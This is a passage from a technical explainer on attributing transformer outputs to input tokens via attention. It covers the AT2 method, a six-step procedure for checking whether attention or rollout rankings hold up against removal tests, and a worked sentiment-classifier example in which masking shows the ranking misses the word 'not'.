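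For text, AT2, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that learns from removals how much each head's attention should count, is a compromise between cheap attention and expensive removal tests. It gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ and scores a token or sentence $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \theta_{l,h}\, \text{attention}_{l,h}(s),$$

where the attention is what $s$ receives while the model writes its response. Some heads are far more useful than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head attended to the three distances in the text, while others attended to unrelated words. The plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

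Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new response took less than half as long as one forward pass. Comparable methods that need no training use at least 32 passes per response, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 2,000 responses. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Trimming the context with AT2's scores improved answers to HotpotQA questions more than trimming it with averaged attention.

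Even a good AT2 score shows only that a sentence influenced the response. The sentence may not support what the response says, so a user who wants a citation still has to read it.

### A procedure for checking a ranking

These six steps test whether a ranking is stable and whether it matches what the model does. There are no established cut-offs, so the user has to decide in advance how large a change would matter.

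1. Choose the output position and the layers before looking at the result. For generated text, the right position is the one that predicts the word in question. Repeat the ranking with a slightly different range of layers. If the top tokens change, stop, because the ranking reflects the choice of layers more than the text.

2. Set sink tokens and special tokens aside, and report what share of the score they held. If they held nearly all of it, stop, because the remaining tokens are competing over a tiny remainder. In a left-to-right model, also compute the scores that completely even attention would give. If the ranking is nearly the same, it mostly shows where the tokens stand in the text.

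3. Compare attention weights with norms. If a token falls sharply once its vector's length counts, don't treat its attention weight as evidence that it matters. If the top of the list changes completely, neither ranking is safe without a removal test.

4. Vary the residual weight in rollout, for example from 0.5 to 0.8, which is closer to what norm measurements suggest for BERT-base. If two tokens swap places, don't claim that either is more important. If the shortlist itself changes, measure the residual weight or use a different method.

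5. Compare rankings from several output positions. If positions with clearly different outputs give nearly the same ranking, it can't explain any one of those outputs. For a classifier with a single output position, the ranking may still be right, but only a removal test can show it.

6. Remove the top tokens, one at a time and then together, and compare the effect with removing the same number of low-ranked tokens. If the low-ranked tokens matter as much, reject the ranking. Repeat the test with another way of removing tokens, since the wafer result depended on this choice. If the top tokens matter only when they disappear together, they may be repeating the same information.

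The low-ranked tokens in the last step are an important control. In the industrial audit, Grad-CAM produced smooth, convincing maps for one of the wafer classifiers, but removing pixels in the order it ranked them scored 0.486, barely better than the 0.498 for a random order.

### An illustration with one sentence

In this invented example, a BERT-type classifier labels the restaurant review "The wait was not long" as positive with a probability of 0.90. The user ranks the words by their rollout scores for the classification token, using all layers, and gets the same order with a slightly smaller range of layers. The table leaves out the classification and separator tokens, which hold 61% of the rollout score, and rescales the scores of the five words to sum to 1. The last column shows the probability of "positive" after masking each word.

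| Word | Rollout, residual weight 0.5 | Rollout, residual weight 0.8 | Norm-based | Rollout for the position of "wait" | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| wait | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| not | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| long | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Most of the checks look good. The special tokens hold a large share of the total, but far from all of it, and changing the residual weight doesn't affect the order. The ranking from the position of "wait" is different, so the rows haven't collapsed. The norm-based ranking also puts "long" first, but it moves "not" from third to second. A user who planned to test only two words should therefore test three.

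The ranking then fails the removal test as an explanation. Masking "long" lowers the probability to 0.64, but masking "not" lowers it to 0.12 and flips the label, so telling the customer that the model relied mainly on "long" would be misleading. A shortlist of the top three words would still have worked, as would the top two if the user had ranked them by norm.

Masking each word in a five-word input takes only five extra passes, so ranking the words first saves almost nothing. For a 5,000-token contract, masking only the top-ranked tokens could save thousands of passes, but the user would then have to rely on a sample of low-ranked tokens to check whether the ranking had missed a word like "not".
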